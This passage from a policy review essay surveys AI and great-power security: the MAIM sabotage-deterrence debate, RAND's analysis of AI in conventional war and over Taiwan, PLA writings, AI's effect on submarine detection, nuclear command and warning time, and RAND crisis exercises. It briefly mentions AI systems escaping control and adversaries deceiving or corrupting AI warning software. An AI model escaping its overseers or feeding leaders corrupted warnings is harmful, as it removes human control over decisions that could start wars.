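They judge each to be absent or doubtful in the case of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja call the comparison with MAD a teaching aid. Under MAIM, a state disables a rival's dangerous project before it is finished, so it doesn't need a force that can survive an attack, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

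That removes the objections about retaliation but creates two other difficulties. First, unlike Iran, China and the United States could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Second, Hendrycks and Khoja want early, mild sabotage to signal that worse will follow, but a developer who mistakes it for a software fault, or blames the wrong country, will not receive the signal.

Mazarr argues, more fundamentally, that the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. A government under MAIM also has to keep judging whether its rival's research has gone too far, while under MAD peace continued as long as nobody attacked.

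Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that the comparison can still supply concepts and warnings where the technologies differ. One reviewed work suggests an arrangement closer to mutual assured destruction, in which states threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks their essential AI infrastructure. Another argues that the superpowers could agree on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other. This argument lends some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's hope that mutual vulnerability would push states towards inspections and enforceable agreements.

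### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Mazarr, by contrast, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Even a brilliant discovery takes years to test and manufacture, so no single moment would give one state total dominance. He worries more about separate dangers, such as a terrorist who designs a pathogen or an AI system that escapes control. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little to prevent most of these.

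He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and could cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would prepare to withstand attacks and accidents by dispersing and defending its AI infrastructure, protecting power and water systems, and training people to work through disruption. With these preparations in place, an attacker could not expect to escape retaliation.

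Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough. He also accepts that leaders who expect a sudden breakthrough may act rashly even if they are wrong. His plan has another tension, because the United States would try to see everything China was doing while hiding part of its own programme. China could reasonably do the same. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily fortified race would invite panic.

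Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies less on a forecast. It combines resilience with defences against an enemy's AI-enabled forces. Its priorities are to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options open for later leaders as possible. The strategy is inspired by the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. Unlike MAIM, it would not require Washington to decide when a rival's research had become intolerable, but it offers no way to stop a rival from starting a recursion that nobody could control.

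MAIM depends on data centres staying visible and vulnerable, while both alternatives call for a programme that can survive an attack. Delaney identifies some measures that make sense under either approach, including research on AI safety and on verifying what a rival is doing. Verification would help states enforce a joint slowdown, and it could also reassure a government considering an attack that the rival's data centre posed no threat.

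## Military analyses of conventional war with advanced AI

A state would sabotage a rival's AI programme mainly because it feared what the rival's armed forces could do with the AI. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and six RAND colleagues assess how much AI would change conventional war, which is fought without nuclear weapons. They examine four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They advise the American armed forces to use AI to field forces in large numbers, deceive enemies, delegate command and withstand cyberattacks.

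The study examines what happens once human brainpower no longer limits an army, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. Its findings therefore concern forces that have had time to rebuild themselves around AI. They also depend on the assumption that both rivals are capable and neither has a monopoly on AI. The American defence analyst Paul Scharre (2026) supports that assumption, as he does not expect the United States to have the kind of lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision weapons. If one state had AGI and its rival did not, the findings might not hold.

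### Quantity against quality

Burdette and colleagues expect AI to favour large numbers of weapons over a few excellent ones. The United States has preferred the latter for decades, and AI could reinforce that preference, since better software also makes an expensive aircraft deadlier. But an air force that wants more crewed aircraft has to train more pilots, while software costs almost nothing to copy. An uncrewed aircraft also needs no ejection seat or life support, and its owner can store it for years like a missile. ScienceBlog reports the team's estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie would.

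The study compares forces with a rule that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the start of the First World War. If every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft, a force's strength is the effectiveness of one aircraft multiplied by the square of the number of aircraft. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. Germany's Me 262 jet of 1945 was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51, but three P-51s per jet would have matched it, because three squared is nine. Burdette and colleagues treat a ninefold advantage in lethality as roughly the best that a state can hope for against a capable rival, but this limit is a guess based on history, and AI could make a larger advantage possible.

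The rule can also show when it is better to buy many cheaper weapons than fewer expensive ones. In an example with illustrative numbers, two states each spend $8 billion. One buys 100 crewed jets at $80 million each, about the price of an American F-35, and the other buys 400 drones at $20 million each. In an hour of combat, a jet shoots down 0.9 drones on average, and a drone shoots down 0.1 jets. At the start, the jets destroy 90 drones an hour, or 22.5% of them, while the drones destroy 40 jets an hour, or 40% of them, so the jets run out first.

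Lanchester's rule gives the jets a strength of 9 × 100² = 90,000 and the drones a strength of 400² = 160,000. When the last jet is destroyed, about 265 drones remain (√(160,000 − 90,000)). The drones' owner has lost $2.7 billion worth of aircraft and destroyed $8 billion worth.

The result changes if drones cost more, or if the aircraft fight separate duels, where a side's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of each aircraft and to the number of aircraft, rather than to the square of that number.

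| Price of a drone | Drones for $8 billion | If all aircraft fight at once | If they fight in duels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 800 | Drones win, 742 left | Jets win, 11 left |
| $20 million | 400 | Drones win, 265 left | Jets win, 56 left |
| $30 million | 267 | Jets win, 46 left | Jets win, 70 left |
| $40 million | 200 | Jets win, 75 left | Jets win, 78 left |

With equal budgets, the drones win a general battle if a jet costs more than three times as much as a drone, but they win a series of duels only if it costs more than nine times as much. RAND's estimate is 4.7 times, so on these assumptions the winner depends on the type of battle. The drones also have to arrive together. If the 400 drones come in two waves of 200, the jets defeat both waves and about 33 jets survive. An air force may have to send its drones in waves if it has few runways or if the drones lack the range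 to gather in one place.

In ScienceBlog's example, 950 drones beat 300 jets "every time". But the margin is thin, with the drones' strength at 902,500 and the jets' at 810,000. If each jet were eleven times as effective as a drone instead of nine, the jets would win.

Costs are also in dispute. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks points out that most of a fighter's cost has nothing to do with carrying a pilot. Experts quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA Drones Could Cost Less Than $1,200 per Pound* expect an uncrewed "wingman" to cost at most two-thirds as much per pound as a crewed fighter. At two-thirds, a drone as heavy as the $80 million jet would cost about $53 million, so $8 billion could buy 150 of them, and they would lose. Most of the saving would therefore have to come from building smaller aircraft, which carry less fuel and fewer weapons and may be less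 effective.

Armed forces also tend to make cheap weapons expensive. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* names the Pentagon's process for setting requirements as one reason aircraft costs keep rising. Burdette and colleagues warn against adding costly features to drones and say commanders must accept losing some drones.

### Hiding against finding

AI can search satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals faster than people can, which should make forces easier to find. Christian Brose, head of strategy at the arms company Anduril, predicted that hiding would become "far more difficult, if not impossible" (quoted in Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, 2026). Burdette and colleagues expect hiding to remain possible because AI can also run "fog of war machines", which would direct decoys, generate false radio traffic and move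 troops while no satellite is overhead. These systems might also reveal some real units on purpose to add to the confusion.

Decoys work by making real targets a small share of the apparent ones. Suppose 10 missile launchers are hidden among 90 decoys and an AI system labels 90% of each correctly. It flags 9 launchers and 9 decoys as targets, so half the missiles fired at flagged targets are wasted. With 990 decoys, it flags 99 decoys along with the 9 launchers, and only one missile in 12 is aimed at a real launcher. The defender benefits as long as decoys are much cheaper than missiles.

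The study adds a mathematical argument. To build one picture from many sensors, a computer has to work out which reports refer to the same object. If three sensors each report ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the reports, and adding ten decoys raises that to a number with 37 digits. This kind of problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst cases, and a gunner may need only a good guess. Planning a deception is also a difficult calculation. A stronger argument is that AI cannot analyse information its sensors never collected.

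The judgement therefore depends on cheap decoys that can fool radar, heat sensors and cameras at the same time. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued in *Military Deception* that misdirection was gaining the advantage, but Geist is also one of the 2026 study's seven authors, so the two works are not independent. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* similarly describes AI as excellent at finding objects in clutter but easy to fool. Submarines and mobile nuclear missiles need separate analysis because the sensors used to find them have different physical limits.

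### Central or delegated command

AI could centralise command, because one system at headquarters could read every report and direct every unit. It could also decentralise command through swarms of drones that make their own decisions. Burdette and colleagues expect armies to keep a mix of the two called mission command, in which senior leaders set the objective and local units decide how to achieve it. AI makes both levels more capable, but headquarters and units at the front each still know things the other does not.

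This assumes that sensors can't all send everything they record to headquarters without delay. If they could, local units would have little private knowledge left, and central control would look better. But a capable enemy will jam, hack and cut communication links. CNAS (2021) advised the Pentagon to stop pursuing perfect information and get better than its rivals at fighting without it, since the highly centralised Chinese and Russian forces might cope badly.

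### Cyber offence against cyber defence

At present an attacker needs to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while the defender has to protect all of it. AI could increase the attacker's advantage by finding flaws faster. Burdette and colleagues think AI could instead begin to favour defenders by helping programmers write code with far fewer flaws. But the AI that guards a network is itself a target, and an attacker who took it over could gain access to everything.

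RAND's scenario *The New '90s* assumes that AI favours attackers. AI could favour attackers at some times and defenders at others. Armed forces keep old software for decades, so for some years attackers may have powerful AI while defenders still depend on code that people wrote. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews earlier arguments and draws on consultations with several of the people who made them, but notes that it probably missed aspects of the question. Evidence from real networks is a better guide than argument to which side AI favours.

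### What Chinese military writers expect

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), call their adoption of AI "intelligentisation". Xi Jinping presented it in 2020 as the last of three steps. Mechanisation gives the PLA enough modern weapons, informatisation collects and shares the data they produce, and intelligentisation uses AI to manage the data and automate the weapons. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-linked journals between January 2024 and July 2025, along with press articles and officers' statements.

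These writers mostly want a faster kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Two authors from an air defence brigade describe a system that works rather like a taxi app. Software would issue a live list of targets, compare the available weapons and assign each target to one of them, so commanders would no longer choose in advance which weapon attacks which target.

The Chinese writers and RAND largely agree about quantity. Major General Zeng Haiqing expects large groups of cheap uncrewed vehicles, aircraft and submarines to overwhelm an enemy's defences. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology think uncrewed systems will eventually be as numerous as crewed ones and then become the "main actors" in war. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that the university's researchers were testing software that lets one person control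 more than 200 drones.

PLA writers and RAND differ more on whether AI will favor finding enemy forces or hiding from them. Many PLA writers expect AI to merge data from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace into a precise picture of the battlefield, while RAND expects a clever enemy to fill that picture with decoys. Some Chinese writers share RAND's doubt. Two predict that AI will "change the nature of the fog of war" and warn that an enemy could deceive the PLA's systems with fake signals, maps and videos.

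The sharpest difference is in command. RAND's *How China Thinks About Command and Control* (2025) describes centralised command as the Chinese tradition and considers whether the PLA might move to mission command. The PLA worries about the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Wang and colleagues suggest it might use advanced AI to make up for these weaknesses. AI could let weak officers act more independently or let headquarters bypass them. If headquarters bypassed them, the PLA would depend heavily on communications that RAND expects an enemy to disrupt. Chinese researchers are still working on the problems of limited bandwidth, delays and interference.

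Chinese writers pay little attention to escalation or to AI that acts outside human control. One exception is an article by three university researchers, who warn that autonomous weapons would make a "hegemonic country" more willing to intervene abroad. RAND's dissertation on robots and war raised the same worry about America's competitors.

Articles in journals and official newspapers are weak evidence of what an army can do. Wang and colleagues found units using AI in warehouses, but only conceptual discussion of faster kill chains and cooperating swarms. They also judged that the AI of late 2025 was good at spotting targets but too brittle for complex tactical decisions. AI has improved since, so their judgement about tactical decisions may soon be out of date.

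### Who would attack first over Taiwan

Large numbers of cheap drones could help either side in a war over Taiwan, so quantity alone does not show which side would gain by starting one. Cheap drones and missiles on Taiwan would help it resist a landing, because a Chinese invasion fleet would consist of a limited number of large ships crossing more than 100 kilometres of open water. But China could also use cheap drones to bombard or blockade the island from nearby, while many American aircraft would have to come from as far away as Guam, about 2,700 kilometres off. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) think large numbers of cheap drones could help the United States deter or defeat a rival with bigger forces, but Wang and colleagues note that China already leads the world in making them.

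Lanchester's rule shows how much a surprise attack could help. Two equal forces of 100 aircraft would wipe each other out in an open fight. If one side first destroyed 30 of the other's aircraft on the ground, it would win the battle that followed with about 71 of its own left. Large air bases at known locations therefore give an enemy reason to strike early, whichever side owns them. Dispersed drones, decoys, local commanders who can fight on without headquarters, and software with fewer flaws would all reduce the advantage of striking early. If both sides made the changes that RAND recommends to the United States, they could have less incentive to strike first in a crisis over Taiwan than they do now.

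Deception can be dangerous because false radio traffic and decoys can also disguise preparations for an attack. AI in warehouses and transport could shorten those preparations, and Wang and colleagues say that analysts may have to revise their estimates of how quickly the PLA can mobilise. Taiwan and the United States would then have less warning and might respond to weaker signs of an attack. Delegating command also increases the risk that a local officer will escalate without permission, as Soviet officers did when they shot down an American plane over Cuba in 1962.

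The transition could be more dangerous than the end state. The study concludes that the advantage may go to the side that reorganises best, whatever the quality of its algorithms. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, likewise expects organisation, culture and doctrine to shape AI's effect on the balance of power. A state that reorganised first could be tempted to use its lead while it lasted. Its slower rival would face the commitment problem if it expected the lead to keep growing. Layton, citing RAND research, describes a long war in which American industry replaces losses too slowly and the country's technological edge shrinks. A government that expected this would also have a reason to strike hard at the start.

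### Analysis without combat data

Burdette and colleagues call their assessment preliminary. They can show which conditions must hold for quantity or deception to win, and a reader who rejects a condition can see what follows, but they cannot supply the numbers, such as how effective a jet is relative to a drone. The 400 drones in the example beat 100 jets if a jet is less than 16 times as effective as a drone, and lose if it is more. A planner who estimates the ratio at between 5 and 25 cannot tell which side would win. That uncertainty should make a careful government wait, but leaders who already want a war can choose the end of the range that supports it.

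The equation is also uncertain. In 1954 the analyst J. H. Engel found that Lanchester's square law closely matched American losses on Iwo Jima, but later researchers found that it fitted air fighting in the Battle of Britain poorly. One reason for such failures is that figures for an aircraft's lethality in the air leave out its vulnerability during takeoff and landing. Allied pilots often attacked Me 262 jets at those times, when the jets' speed was no help.

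Armed forces can measure some of the missing numbers in peacetime. They can count how many drones a base launches in an hour, learn what a factory charges for the thousandth drone, and test whether decoys fool their own sensors. It is much harder to measure how quickly an enemy would adapt. PLA researchers have the same difficulty. They lack real data on complex air combat and propose to fill the gap partly with simulations.

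## Technical analyses of nuclear forces, the undersea and space

AI would have to work far more reliably to upset nuclear deterrence than to change a conventional battle. An air force that destroys 90% of its enemy's aircraft has probably won the air war, but a state that destroys 90% of its enemy's nuclear weapons may still lose several cities to the rest. AI might upset deterrence by helping a state find the submarines and mobile missiles that would retaliate against it, by helping it attack or confuse the enemy's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), or by leaving leaders less time to decide. Engineers can use physics to check many claims about finding weapons, but claims about command systems and leaders depend more on how people would behave in a crisis.

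### How a navy finds a submarine

A missile submarine depends on hiding, because it is nearly defenceless once an enemy knows where it is, as *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) explains. To sink one, a navy has to:

1. put a sensor close enough to pick up a trace of the submarine, usually its sound;
2. separate that trace from the noise of waves, ships and animals;
3. discard false alarms;
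4. follow the submarine after the first contact;
5. bring a weapon within reach before losing it again.

AI helps most with separating a submarine's trace from the noise and discarding false alarms, since both tasks require recognising patterns in data. It can also predict where the submarine will go next. It helps much less with moving sensors or weapons closer to the submarine.

Engineers describe passive sonar, which only listens, with a sum in decibels, a logarithmic measure of loudness:

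signal excess = submarine's noise − loss over distance − (background noise − gain from using many sensors together) − detection threshold

The sonar detects the submarine if the result is above zero. Suppose, for illustration, that the submarine's noise is 110 decibels, the background 70, the gain 20 and the threshold 10. The sound can then lose up to 50 decibels on its way to the sensor and still be detected. If it spreads evenly in all directions, it loses that much in about 316 metres. Software that recognised a signal 6 decibels fainter would double the range to about 630 metres.

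To cover a patrol area of a million square kilometres, about the size of Egypt, a navy would then need roughly 800,000 sensors instead of 3.2 million. A barrier across a strait 300 kilometres wide is more practical, needing about 240 sensors instead of 475. Sound sometimes carries much farther than in this example, which would reduce the number of sensors needed in both cases. But a barrier shows only that a submarine has passed. A day later, a submarine moving quietly at 5 knots could be anywhere in an area the size of Scotland.

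A large sensor network would also raise many false alarms. If 10,000 sensors each make one judgement an hour, and one judgement in 10,000 is a false alarm, the network raises 24 false alarms a day. If a real submarine passes once a week and sets off one alarm, only one alarm in 169 is genuine. Software that raised a tenth as many false alarms would improve this to about one in 18.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, doubts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that better software alone is enough to find submarines. Underwater drones are small, have little power and cannot easily send messages through water. Even in the narrow waters that British and Chinese submarines must cross, a navy would need so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well.

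### Other traces, and a century of science in a decade

A steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Until recently, magnetic detectors worked only from low altitude and at short range, according to City St George's, a London university. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor has to be 1,000 times as sensitive to work ten times as far away. A sensor that sensitive will also pick up more natural magnetic noise.

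Satellites cannot see a deep submarine directly. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that sunlight fades quickly below 30 to 35 metres and that radar gets almost no echo from anything under water. Radar might still detect the ripples and temperature differences that a submarine causes at the surface, but a captain can reduce these by going slower and deeper. A submarine's reactor also emits particles called antineutrinos, which the captain cannot hide. However, antineutrinos pass through so much matter without a trace that a detector has to be very large, and JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, was pessimistic about the method in a Cold War study.

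In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one's first patrol, sensing would be 50 years ahead of what planners would otherwise expect at the end of that submarine's service life. One possible route is a material that superconducts, or carries current without resistance, at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use in large numbers. AI shows promise in the search for such materials, but the paper reports no confirmed breakthrough.

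The tenfold speed is an assumption, and the paper doesn't predict dates. Faster research might produce the best possible magnetic sensor sooner, but a submarine's magnetic field would still weaken with the cube of distance, and seawater would still be opaque. A navy would still have to build, lay and power the sensors, and faster research would also help the designers of quiet submarines. The scenario is more useful as a warning to planners than as a forecast, because the newest submarines have to stay hidden into the 2080s and nobody can rule out a surprise over that long.

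In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examines quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and concludes that none poses a meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are survivable now. The only real improvement he finds is an incremental one, from AI processing of passive sonar.

Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warn in *Transparent Oceans?* that hiding submarines from future sensors may become impossible. Asia Times cites a forecast by David Stupples that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, with AI combining data from many kinds of sensor. The best argument against the sceptics is that several poor sensors can together outperform one good one if they fail for different reasons. However, each sensor still has to be close enough to the submarine to pick up a signal.

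Some missile submarine fleets are easier to find than others. Cote (2019) argues that American missile submarines proved survivable in the Cold War while Soviet ones did not, particularly from 1960 to the mid-1970s. Russian and Chinese submarines are still easier for American ones to detect, according to Stefanick (2025), and their ports are close to the territory of American allies. These submarines therefore stay near home, where their own forces can threaten anything hunting them. A modest improvement in American sonar could alarm Russia or China, even though the same improvement in Chinese sonar might hardly worry the United States.

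### Finding every submarine at once

To disarm a rival's submarine fleet, an attacker has to locate every submarine at the same time, because a single survivor can retaliate. If the attacker has a 90% chance of locating each submarine at sea, and finding one doesn't change the chance of finding another, the chance of locating all of them in a group of 10 is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

| Submarines at sea | Each located with probability 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
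|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% | 98% |
| 4 | 6% | 66% | 96% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |

The attacker also has to sink the submarines it finds. If each attack on a located submarine has a 90% chance of success, the chance of destroying all ten falls to about 12%, and on average about two survive. An American missile submarine carries up to 20 missiles, each with room for several warheads.

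The weak assumption is that the chance of finding each submarine is independent of the others. If one flaw, such as a broken code or a noise that all the boats share, gave away every submarine, the chance of finding all ten could approach 90%. Small fleets are less protected because an enemy has fewer submarines to find. Britain normally has one or two missile submarines at sea, and its enemies know where the others dock.

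### Missiles on trucks

Russia, China and North Korea also hide nuclear missiles by moving them around on trucks. AI is more useful against these missiles than against submarines, because satellites and drones can photograph a truck. But an attacker has to track every launcher at once, send the locations to its weapons and strike before the launchers move. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres during a missile's 30-minute flight. Armed drones overhead would shorten that delay, if they could survive in the enemy's airspace.

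In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and an official American survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Forces now have better tools for finding mobile missiles. In the 2026 war with Iran, according to AI Frontiers, American drones loitered to find hidden missiles before Iran could fire them. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the United States could tolerate missing some.

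The idea of using AI to find a rival's nuclear forces dates from the 1980s. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes an American project from that time that tried to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missiles. It also reports on three workshops that RAND held in 2017. At one, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target retaliatory forces. A group that included an expert on machine-made fakes disagreed, because states could deceive the tracking software. AI has changed too much since then for the workshops to settle the matter, but it remains true that a tracking system can frighten a rival even if it does not work.

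*Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate. Russia has nevertheless developed Burevestnik, which could fly long, roundabout routes to avoid missile defences.

### Satellites, warning and command

Satellites are used to search for missile-carrying trucks, and they are also part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Early-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars detect the missiles later in flight. The two kinds of sensor fail for different reasons, so operators can check one against the other. In the 1983 false alarm that Petrov judged correctly, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches, and ground radars never confirmed an attack.

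An enemy might try to destroy or blind the satellites that warn of missile launches. China shot down one of its own satellites in 2007, and the United States, India and Russia have since done the same, all in low orbits. Many warning satellites are about 36,000 kilometres up, which a missile would take hours to reach, but an attacker could jam them, hack their ground stations or move another satellite close to them in advance. AI could help the attacker steer the approaching satellite and help the defender notice it. A network of many small satellites, such as the United States is building, would be harder to blind than a few large ones.

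The American satellites that warn of nuclear attack also detect the shorter-range missiles used in conventional war. An enemy might therefore blind them to protect its conventional missiles, and Washington could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. Horowitz, who thinks many fears about AI and nuclear war assume unusually foolish behaviour, accepts that mixing nuclear and conventional command systems weakens his case.

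AI could also corrupt the information that leaders receive. An attacker could use it to find flaws in NC3 software or send false data to sensors. Pruet and colleagues add that a breakthrough in code-breaking could expose military communications and make forged messages more likely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that officers may mistake a malfunction for an enemy attack, especially if they cannot trace how a program reached its output. They might also dismiss a genuine warning. A state whose command system has been confused would still be armed, and it might fire early or pass launch authority to subordinates, much as Perimeter's designers intended.

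Military planners use "left of launch" to mean disabling a missile before it leaves the ground. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements to argue that AI is entering the systems that predict launches and choose what to disable. A state that expected to lose its missiles this way would have a reason to fire them sooner.

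### Minutes to decide

Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a warning and choose a response. AI Frontiers expects hypersonic gliders, which use AI to manoeuvre, to cut this to less than ten minutes. Ground radars detect a glider later than a ballistic warhead because the glider flies lower, but satellites can detect the heat of the rocket that launches it. A state with working warning satellites would therefore lose less time than one without them.

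Leaders also have to know how far to trust an alarm. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. On the worst day of a crisis, when the chance might be one in 100, an alarm is 91% likely to be real. AI that raised a tenth as many false alarms would increase that probability to 99%.

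A leader would then have good reason to believe a false alarm just when it could do the most harm. Nobody could be sure of the improved error rate either, because the program would have learned from simulated attacks. Petrov relied partly on knowledge from outside the system; he did not expect a real American attack to begin with only five missiles.

Warning software that missed fewer real attacks would also help deterrence. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that a first strike is more likely to succeed if the victim's warning system fails to detect it.

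### Which states might automate retaliation

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. An enemy gains less by killing a country's leaders if a machine will retaliate anyway. Horowitz expects this reasoning to appeal mainly to states that doubt their forces would survive a first strike. A state that is sure it can retaliate can wait out a doubtful warning, so it has little reason to risk an accidental launch.

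He finds some support in what states have done. In 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted people aboard the new B-21, particularly for nuclear missions. Russia, which considers its conventional forces inferior, has shown interest in uncrewed bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be tempted by such systems.

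These examples fit the argument but are a weak test of it. If experts are right that Russia can still retaliate, its interest in such weapons must come from its leaders' fears, which outsiders infer partly from the weapons themselves. A better test would be whether Pakistan automates while the United States, under the same technical conditions, does not.

Horowitz adds that autocrats may like machines because they distrust their own officers. AI Frontiers concludes instead that such rulers are even less willing to hand over important decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. Both views could be right if a ruler keeps the decision and automates the steps that carry it out.

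AI Frontiers gives several more reasons why AI will not itself start a nuclear war. Enemies could manipulate a program's inputs, and voters would object. Armed forces would gain little, since AI is most useful for finding many moving targets quickly, while nuclear plans mostly cover large targets chosen beforehand. A study of more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related requests for proposals found none about nuclear decisions, although a secret programme might not appear among them.

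There is some historical support for this argument. Geist and Lohn report that Soviet leaders, who feared an attack on themselves, apparently rejected a fully automatic "Dead Hand" and kept a person in Perimeter's launch process. The argument is convincing for launch orders, but less so for the information leaders use when deciding whether to give them. AI Frontiers itself predicts that AI will make people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, miscalculation and faster weapons.

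### Promises and practice

In a joint paper for a 2022 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An American defence law for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop.

The Biden-Xi statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not limit AI in early warning or in advice to leaders, and it provides for no inspections. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American officials, presents the statement as only a starting point. Horowitz's list of states that have made such pledges does not include Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel. He expects states that doubt their second-strike forces to be less willing to sign an agreement on human control,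 so an agreement may leave out the states where it is most needed.

Current practice is only partly public. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track launches. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Michael Depp say that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continues on using it to protect NC3 from cyberattack. The New Republic's account is more alarming, but both could be true if AI is first used for cybersecurity and launch prediction, where it doesn't control a weapon. Russian media have said that Perimeter still exists and uses some form of AI, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

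### Answers to the five questions

AI does not yet give a state a good reason to strike first at a rival with many submarines at sea. The temptation to strike first is stronger against a state with few submarines or launchers. It may be strongest in space, because blinding a warning satellite is most useful before it has sent any warning.

American second-strike forces look safe for now. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to find than American ones, and a small force of mobile missiles may be easier still. States can respond by dispersing their weapons, but dispersal may alarm a rival. An early launch of Russia's Burevestnik cruise missile, for example, could look like preparation for an attack.

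Attribution is difficult under water and in orbit. When the Russian submarine *Kursk* sank in 2000 after a torpedo exploded on board, senior Russian officers blamed a collision with a foreign submarine. A satellite that goes silent may have failed, hit debris or come under attack. AI could help investigators, but they might not finish before a leader had to decide how to respond.

AI's effect on the time available for decisions will differ between states. States with surviving satellites and secure submarines can safely wait for better information, but states without them may feel that they must decide sooner.

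A state would probably notice a rival building a new network of thousands of seabed sensors years before it was complete, but if the rival improved an existing sonar network with a software update, the state might not notice until the rival began to follow its submarines.

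## Crisis exercises with human players

Researchers study how leaders might act in a crisis by giving experienced people an invented one and recording what they choose and why. They do this because engineers can estimate how far away sonar will detect a submarine, but not what a president will do on learning that an enemy has detected it. Prussian officers trained with similar exercises in the 1820s. Recent exercises about AI mostly concern attribution and the time available to decide, because players have to act before they know what has happened.

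### Two hours as the president's advisers

RAND calls its exercises "Day After AGI". RAND had earlier used the same format to study nuclear proliferation, and then in the 1990s its *Strategic Information Warfare* applied the format to attacks on computer and telecommunications networks.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the current version in their account of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Ten to sixteen players act as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security. A player acting as secretary of state speaks for that department's interests but doesn't have to imitate any real secretary. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They ask questions, argue about aims, review options that their imaginary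 staffs have prepared, and recommend a course to the president. A second briefing then describes how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and the players deliberate again. At the end, the facilitator asks how they now judge their first answers.

The useful product of these exercises is a record of the players' reasoning. Notetakers write down the questions that mattered most in the discussion and the tools and plans that players wished they had, and analysts compare the notes from several runs. The designers write the second turn in advance, so the players' choices in the first turn don't change it. This makes the runs easy to compare and lets busy officials play without preparation. But no opposing team responds to the players' moves, so the exercise can show that people favour a risky option but not whether it would have led to war.

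According to Rich Girven, who works on the series, RAND had run 52 of these exercises when it published its first account of them in October 2025. They used nine scenarios and took more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out at about 13 people per run. RAND now reports hundreds of simulations on its web page *"Day After" AGI Games*.

### A rival's crash programme

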